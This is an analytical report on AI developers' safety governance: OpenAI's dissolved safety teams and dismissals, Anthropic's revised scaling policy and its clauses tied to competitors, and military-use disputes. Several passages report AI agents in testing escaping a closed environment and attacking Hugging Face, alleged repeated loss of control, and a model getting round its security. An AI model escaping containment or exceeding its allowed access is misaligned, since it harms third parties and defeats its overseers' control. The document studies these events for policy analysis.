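"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked companies for four commitments: to drop bans on criticism about risk; to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body; to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets; and not to punish anyone who released confidential information about risk after other channels had failed. The last was the most contentious. A company in a race can reasonably fear that a leak will help its competitors, and an employee may be wrong about how serious a risk is. But if the company alone decides what counts as confidential, it can use the label to hide a danger. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new safety committee.

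### Two smaller teams

Miles Brundage, who ran OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's members elsewhere. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) described the team's task as thinking about policies to help both the company and society at large. Brundage had helped write the 2019 paper with Askell and Hadfield on how competing developers could cooperate.

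In a farewell essay, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready for AGI. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He said he was leaving mainly to work on policy for the whole industry, with more independence and fewer limits on what he could publish. If OpenAI's leaders did agree that the company wasn't ready, closing the team that advised it on readiness invites criticism. But Brundage's complaint was milder than Leike's, and he did not accuse OpenAI of closing the team to go faster.

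OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. The company transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the transfers and attributed them to routine reorganisation in a fast-moving business.

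Reports differ on what this team was for. The Next Web calls it the successor to Superalignment, while Ropek quotes an OpenAI description about making AI "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Platformer reports that OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission. If Platformer is right, the team did little reviewing, and OpenAI lost less by closing it than its name suggests. Counting it as another lost safety team would then overstate the pattern.

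### What happened to Preparedness

Preparedness matters most to ethical review, because it ran the tests that OpenAI's leaders rely on when deciding whether to release a model. Aleksander Madry, who led the team, moved to other research in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson then told the newsletter Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months and was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". A former employee told the newsletter that even from inside the company, "I could never really tell what we had promised". Dylan Scandinaro took over Preparedness in February 2026.

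That summer many of the people responsible for safety and ethics left. Agarwal and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over from Heidecke. According to an explanation quoted by The Next Web, the change would bring a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Achiam left in August, as did Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been in the job for less than a year.

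In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the story, then added that the site should have asked OpenAI for comment first. An OpenAI spokesperson had told the site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The newspaper and OpenAI agree that the company divided responsibility by subject, with different senior people handling biological risk and cyber risk, but they disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. The newspaper described senior staff within other teams, whereas OpenAI described leads who all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro moved to other work, according to Famesystems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in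 Two Years* (2026), a second-hand account of the newspaper's report.

Some of this dispute is about a word. The quality of review depends more on whether someone still combines the results. A model might be only moderately good at biology and at hacking, yet still be able to break into a laboratory's computers and use what it finds there. Constantin argued that no single team now has a complete view. If the leads do report to Jain, Jain may have one, given enough time and staff to do more than collect their reports.

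OpenAI's spokesperson listed leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI that improves itself, which are the three dangers that the older Preparedness Framework tracks. The newer Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, but the spokesperson named no lead for either. An omission from a short statement to a journalist proves little, but the Midas Project complained of the same gap over loss of control the next month.

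Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Microsoft and Meta had made the same argument for embedding. The Financial Times also found frustrated and burnt-out staff, and one source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough.

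### The Hugging Face attack and three dismissals

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later brought in METR to investigate.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the company, puts the end of Preparedness "right before" the attack. The Financial Times reports that OpenAI split the team afterwards, in which case the split can't have helped cause the attack. It would still be an odd time to break up the staff who assess this kind of danger. But a company that has just had a serious failure has good reason to reorganise its safety work, and the old arrangement had not prevented the attack.

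In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company wrote on X that an investigation had found they broke clear rules on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak wrote that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR about the attack, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. They said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared.

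OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the three had disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the leak was genuine or a pretext. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, which could be true even if the dismissals were justified. An employee who doesn't know what they are allowed to say will probably say less to an outside evaluator, and evaluators learn much of what they know from employees. The "Right to Warn" signatories had tried to settle a similar dispute in advance two years earlier.

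### California's allegations

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. Bonta makes the allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has yet tested them.

The central allegation is that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Bonta supports it with narrower claims:

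- OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.
- It broke its own internal policies and continued with experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
- It assured customers and the public that it had strict controls, which was misleading.
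- It obstructed the state's inquiry by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That number deserves more weight than the claim about culture because it supposedly comes from OpenAI, which can easily contradict it if it is wrong. But it is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were or how many tests OpenAI ran.

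Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that he is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000 per defendant. CTech puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $40 billion, so the court-ordered changes would matter far more than the penalties, unless the court counts far more violations.

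OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with misbehaving models. It said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a process for disclosing further incidents. It promised to keep working with Bonta's office. In a statement that Smalley quotes, it complained that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the big AI developers had found.

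That last point has some support, as CTech mentions reports of similar behaviour by models from Anthropic and Meta. If several developers have had the same trouble, OpenAI's reorganisations are less likely to be the main explanation. Competition could still explain it, because these companies are rivals and a shared pressure to move quickly could produce similar failures in each of them. The complaint's opening pages do not establish whether competition was a cause, because Bonta blames growth and speed there without naming a rival.

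### What OpenAI added

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, and later advised the US government on AI safety. With his appointment, the board that controls the company again includes an expert on the dangers of AI.

Critics consider the appointment less significant. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that OpenAI had to add such a director. Its October 2025 agreement with California, which allowed it to restructure, required the foundation to add one more director within a year who did not also sit on the company's board. Even now, only two of the 11 directors, Christiano and Zico Kolter, meet that description. But the agreement did not require the new director to be a safety researcher, so OpenAI deserves some credit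 for choosing one. Christiano can question executives and ask for documents, but he has only one vote.

The new review rules may prove more important. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* and required one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its release. The first review partly addresses Marius Hobbhahn's objection that checks just before launch come too late.

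A safety case also changes the effect of rushed testing. If release depends on test scores, testers who have only a week may find nothing, and the company can then release the model. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developers, so a week of shallow testing leaves their argument incomplete and the model should not be released. This works only if the people judging the argument are willing to reject it. OpenAI's leaders still make the decision, and the rules are too new for anyone to know how often they will refuse a release.

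### Several explanations for one pattern

From May 2024 to July 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams concerned with the long-term risks of AI and divided the work of a fourth. No published document shows a leader closing a safety team because of a rival, but some of the people involved believe competition contributed. Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser in OpenAI's early years, said the company was increasingly cutting corners on safety testing to get ahead of business competitors, according to Value the Markets' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*. OpenAI has cited competition as a reason for changing its legal form. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had evolved its structure "in the face of intense competition from for-profit companies".

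Each closure also has a more ordinary explanation. Superalignment and AGI Readiness both ended when their leaders left, though Leike's account suggests he left because his team was already losing. In 2026 OpenAI was reorganising almost everything before an expected public share sale. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left in the same week as the news about the head of ethics. One source called the departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, and another said Brockman hoped the new leadership would overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Rivalry therefore influenced the wider reorganisation, but the people it pushed out included those selling products as well as those checking them.

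Showing that safety teams fared worse than others would require a count of how often OpenAI dissolves teams of every kind. A company growing this fast probably dissolves many, and journalists rarely report the closure of teams such as marketing groups. Staff numbers, computing budgets and the number of launches that reviewers delayed would be even better evidence, but OpenAI doesn't publish them in a form that allows comparison over time.

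The loss of continuity is easier to establish. Preparedness had at least three heads in under three years, and the employees who knew what OpenAI had promised kept moving or leaving. Such changes can weaken a commitment even if nobody decides to break it. OpenAI pledged computing power for one team's work, and ten months later that team no longer existed. The November rules apply to each model at fixed points in its development, whichever team does the work, so they are more likely to survive the next reorganisation.

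## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's November rules might still apply after its next reorganisation, but the company can rewrite them. California requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but developers can amend those frameworks. Several frameworks have also allowed the company to take fewer precautions if its competitors do.

### From threshold to pause

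A safety framework commits a company in advance to acting on what its reviewers find. It usually works like this:

1. The company sets a threshold, such as the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.
2. It names the precautions that a model past the threshold needs.
3. If the precautions aren't ready, it delays training or release until they are.

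Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, crosses the biological threshold in March, but the filters meant to block dangerous questions won't be ready until June. Under these three steps, the company delays the launch by three months. Adding a clause about competitors would let the company launch in March if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker filters.

The argument for launching is that Heron adds little danger, because anyone who wants a weapon could already get help from the rival's model. Developers call this added danger marginal risk. The argument is reasonable if the rival's model is just as capable and as easy to get. It is weaker if Heron gives better help, or if the rival might soon repair its filters. The reviewers' findings about Heron are the same in either case, but the decision now also depends on another company's product, which they are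 much less able to examine.

### Anthropic's promise before 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that the company described the policy as a public promise to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. This promise implied a pause whenever the measures weren't ready.

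The promise always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its precautions if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent precautions. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate the danger.

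Few people seem to have read the policy that way. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 revision, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He also pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct the impression.

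### When Anthropic would now delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out three situations in which Anthropic makes a promise that depends on competitors. The last row of this table is not in the appendix, but follows from the other three.

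| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | Its promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that its precautions contain catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
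| A rival has a better precaution | Strong evidence that it is much better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless rival is level or close behind | None | None |

The promise in the second row requires good evidence about all competitors, so one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. The company has therefore promised to wait when it would lose little by waiting or when everyone else is waiting too, but not when it is under the most pressure. The first row resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows.

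Both promises to delay also cover only "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that could help make a biological weapon but couldn't speed up research this much would not trigger either promise. Anthropic separately committed to keep its protections against that danger at least as strong as its existing ones, which include filters, access controls and security against theft, whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any precaution already in place, but find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet these remaining commitments.

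Anthropic must explain its decision if it proceeds in the situation in the last row. It publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If it concludes that the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, and justifies proceeding partly by comparing itself with rivals, the report must cover the competition and how it affected the decision. If that comparison plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. These rules make a decision to proceed more visible and somewhat harder to make, but they don't require a delay.

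The company revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the three situations and their promises. Two changes do affect when it might delay:

- Since version 3.1, in April, the appendix has included a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic described that revision as mostly clarification. Considering a pause is not a promise to make one.
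- Versions 3.1 and 3.4 redefined the threshold for a highly capable model. Anthropic's models must now be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress must double in a way that automation could plausibly explain.

A doubling is a demanding test. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to nine times as much computing power, a doubled year has to be equivalent to 81 times as much. Under version 3.4, the threshold is also not met if AI does a growing share of the research but only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic could therefore rely heavily on AI to build its next model without triggering either promise to delay.

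Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change the conditions for a delay. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 mainly rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December 2026.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

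This is some of the most direct evidence that competition weakens review. In the cases at Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, outsiders mostly had to infer the motive, but here Anthropic named its rivals' conduct, in an official document, as its reason for withdrawing a promise. The admission is embarrassing, which makes it more credible, although "we would lose the power to do good" is also a more flattering reason than lost revenue. Anthropic added that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise because of pressure it expected but did not yet face.

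In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said that thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It also blamed slow action by governments, and said that some of the strictest precautions might be impossible for one company to take alone. The research institute RAND describes its top level of security against theft, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

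The old policy may also have encouraged Anthropic to misjudge its own models. Williams and Freund explain that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive precautions or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. A policy without that penalty might produce more candid reviews.

The argument against a company pausing alone depends on three assumptions: that the company is more careful than its rivals, that it would lose its influence if it paused, and that nobody would follow its example. Every frontier developer can believe that it is more careful than its rivals. If they all do, each has the same justification for continuing, and none of them pauses.

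The third assumption is in tension with Anthropic's strategy, which its chief executive calls a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real" but argues that competition can also spread good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice after a few recruits have done so. If rivals copy Anthropic's precautions for fear of losing staff, some might copy a pause too, though a pause would be a far greater sacrifice than most precautions.

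Amodei says this influence works best when Anthropic leads the field, and accepts that leading also speeds up AI development. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic leads its competitors into two races, one towards better precautions and one towards AI far more capable than people. He considers even Anthropic's precautions inadequate, and notes that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, but says the example would be less powerful.

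### Was the old promise ever a constraint?

A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company. Critics therefore argue that if a company can withdraw the promise once competition makes pausing harmful, the promise never constrained it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the new text's central principle is trust, because the company can change the contents at any time. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included the change in a list of complaints about Anthropic, saying that the company had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

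The critics are largely right about the pause. Anthropic kept its promise to pause for more than two years without having to act on it in the hardest case, and then removed it. But calling the policy as a whole "never a constraint" goes too far. Anthropic says it developed better filters against weapons questions to comply with the policy, and those filters exist. The old policy seems to have pushed the company to take the precautions it could manage, which were worth something but less than it had appeared to promise.

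Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later accepted it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used its exception, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and say why. They prefer the last option because they think openly admitting a limit is better than keeping a commitment nobody will follow. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they saw less loss in dropping the promise.

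Revising a policy openly is better than quietly breaking it, because outsiders can then plan for what the company intends to do. But Anthropic had more than these three options. Williams and Freund suggest smaller promises that it could have kept on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. They also worry that companies which copied Anthropic's original policy will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

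In place of some of the old commitments, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it doesn't have to meet. One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways past Anthropic's filters at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. A company can evidently make progress on safety goals without facing a penalty for missing them, but Anthropic chose this goal and graded the result itself, and building a tool doesn't delay a launch as a pause would.

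### What Anthropic did without the promise

Anthropic was holding back a model in the same month that it withdrew the promise. Amodei said the company first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. Until then, a small group of partners used them for cyber defence. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks the delay probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It was one of nine costly decisions that Amodei listed in reply to Calvin, along with the company's dispute with the Pentagon. He was defending his own record, and Mowshowitz suspects that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of the nine. Still, by Amodei's account, the company was ahead and used part of its lead for safety, much as the first situation in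 the appendix would require.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it, whereas OpenAI had delayed its training in September after a model got round its security.

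The November delay counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never pause without an obligation. But it is only six weeks long, and the company could afford it, having just raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have treated the delay as a disaster. This is weak evidence, because it reflects one morning's trading and there were rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Anthropic can end or extend the delay as it sees fit, whereas under the 2023 policy outsiders could at least have asked whether the precautions were ready.

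### Similar clauses at other companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published policies in 2025 that took account of what other developers do. The table compares them with Anthropic's current policy.

| Policy | What others have to do | Effect on the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may reduce the safeguards it requires |
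| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | It may not adopt its own protocols either |
| Meta, February 2025 | Make the same catastrophe possible with their own models | Its rule for halting development may not apply |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Build a highly capable model without a strong argument for its safety | It has made no promise to delay |

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it "may adjust our requirements" in this situation, and set the most detailed conditions for doing so. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

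Google DeepMind's wording was much looser. The company reasoned that its precautions would protect society only if other developers took similar ones, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did. Meta's Frontier AI Framework had no separate clause about competitors, but it required Meta to stop development if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. A model is hardly unique in this way if a competitor's model already enables the same catastrophe, so a rival's release could remove the reason to stop. Meta has since published a newer framework.

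### How one false rumour could loosen two policies

Suppose two fictional companies, Alder and Birch, each require four weeks of outside testing before a release. Each policy also allows the company to shorten its testing to match its rival's.

1. Both companies test for four weeks, but Birch doesn't publish how long its tests take.
2. Alder hears that Birch tested its latest model for one week. In fact, one of Birch's several outside testers had a week and the others had four. Alder believes the rumour, cuts its own testing to one week and announces the change.
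3. Birch reads the announcement and correctly concludes that Alder now tests for one week. It does the same.
4. Alder gets good evidence that Birch tests for one week. Its belief was false when it acted on it, but is now true.

Neither company has broken its policy or has any reason to go back to four weeks, and each can truthfully say it is only matching the other.

Such mistakes can be uncommon at any one release and still be likely over a year. Suppose two companies each release four models a year, and before each release there is an independent 10% chance that the company wrongly believes its rival has cut its tests. The chance of at least one mistake in a year is then 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If checking the facts before each release catches nine out of ten mistakes, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%.

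OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's would help here, provided the companies eventually learn the truth about each other's testing. If Alder believed that Birch tests for one week, it would cut its own tests to two weeks. Birch would have to do more than Alder, so it would test for three. When Alder found that out, it would have to go back to four, and Birch would follow. Real safeguards are harder to compare, because each company can point to the precaution on which it is ahead.

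A verification rule could stop the slide at the second step by letting a company relax a precaution only after an outside evaluator with access to the rival's records has confirmed that the rival dropped it first. The company would have to restore the precaution when the rival does. Under this rule, the evaluator would have found that Birch's testing took four weeks, and Alder would have kept its own testing at four weeks.

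Anthropic's appendix has a different weakness. It obliges a company to match its rivals' precautions only if the company has strong evidence that all of them are careful, whereas OpenAI's clause requires a company that knows nothing about its rival to keep its precautions. If Alder and Birch both adopted Anthropic's rule, both could be careful and still have no obligation to delay, because neither had shown the other evidence of its precautions. Anthropic recognises that it will often lack this information, and hopes that developers will demonstrate their precautions in ways others can check.

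The verification rule also has a drawback. If Birch really had cut its testing to one week, it could refuse to let the evaluator in. Without confirmation, Alder would have to test for four weeks while Birch launched after one. Anthropic no longer promises that kind of unilateral restraint, and the evaluator could prevent that situation only if somebody had the power to make Birch open its records.

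## Military contracts and company limits on use

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, it refused to lift two limits on how the US military could use its models. This time the pressure came from a customer, the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War).

Rivalry between states affects AI companies through their military customers. A government that fears falling behind another country wants the best AI quickly and with few conditions, but ethical reviewers may approve a model only on terms that restrict how the buyer uses it. Heron's reviewers, for instance, might let an army use it to summarise intelligence reports but not to choose targets. If a rival company sells a similar model without that condition, the army can switch, and Heron's developer loses the contract without the review having protected anyone.

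### Google's pledge and its removal

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google supplied some of the technology. When its employees found out, thousands signed a letter in 2018 telling chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google should not be in "the business of war", and some resigned. In June, Google decided not to renew the contract.

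Pichai then published the AI Principles, which Google's RESIN team later used to check projects. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai said Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Maven continued without Google because other contractors, notably the data company Palantir, took over the work.

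Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that supports national security, among other goals. They also promised that Google would respect international law and human rights, and weigh whether a project's benefits substantially exceeded its risks.

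Two senior executives cited rivalry between states when they announced the change. They may also have had commercial reasons, since Google had won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, while the list was still in force. The new principles are harder for reviewers to use, because someone who objects to a weapons project can no longer point to a rule against it and has to persuade colleagues that its risks outweigh its benefits.

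### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

The best record of the 2026 dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

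Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but they ruled out two uses:

- mass surveillance of Americans
- lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets without a person's decision

These limits existed only on paper. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

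In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order was part of an AI strategy that described military AI as a race, and it appeared under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

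Amodei defended the weapons limit by arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the surveillance limit by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, a government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could assemble them into a profile of almost anyone. He told the Pentagon in an email that the proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". The weapons limit, at least, turned a finding about a model into a condition on its use, which is what an ethical review is supposed to do.

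Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. The government did not dispute her account. He gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

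Hegseth's remark about other vendors is unusually direct evidence that competition can undermine the conditions a company sets on the use of its model. Other companies would sell him a model without arguing over its use, so he did not have to show that Anthropic was wrong about Claude.

### The designation

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including non-military work.

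The formal notice that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower, excluding the company from contracts for national security systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, had justified it in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, which called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

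### The staff letter and the rival agreements

As the deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which hundreds of people signed. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to get their employers to accept what Anthropic had refused, and that it was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in. They asked the companies' leaders to put aside their differences and uphold the same two limits.

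The letter addressed a condition in the model by Askell and colleagues, in which a company is more likely to be careful if it trusts its rivals to be careful too. That trust has to extend to every capable supplier. If five hypothetical companies could each supply the Pentagon, and each had an independent 70% chance of refusing its terms, all five would refuse only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Even with a 90% chance each, all five would refuse only 59% of the time. The signatories hoped that one company's refusal would make the next more likely. But they could promise only their own support, since their executives would sign the contracts. xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work.

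Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he shared Anthropic's two limits. Within hours of the move against Anthropic, he announced an agreement to supply OpenAI's models for the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement included both principles and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. After several days of criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance, and Altman admitted the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

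Google followed in April by signing an agreement, according to The Information, a technology news site. Hundreds of its employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. A staff protest had helped end an earlier contract in 2018, but this one did not stop the company from signing.

### Did OpenAI's terms keep Anthropic's limits?

None of the companies has published a full contract. The table compares the limits that Anthropic insisted on with the extracts that OpenAI released and the terms that The Information reported for Google.

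| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI, as revised in March | Google, as reported in April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General permission | Most national security uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law | Mass surveillance "should not" happen without appropriate human oversight |
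| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | They "should not" use the model without appropriate human oversight |
| Means of enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, plus OpenAI's own safeguards, cloud-only use and cleared staff | No right to veto lawful operations, and a duty to help adjust filters on request |

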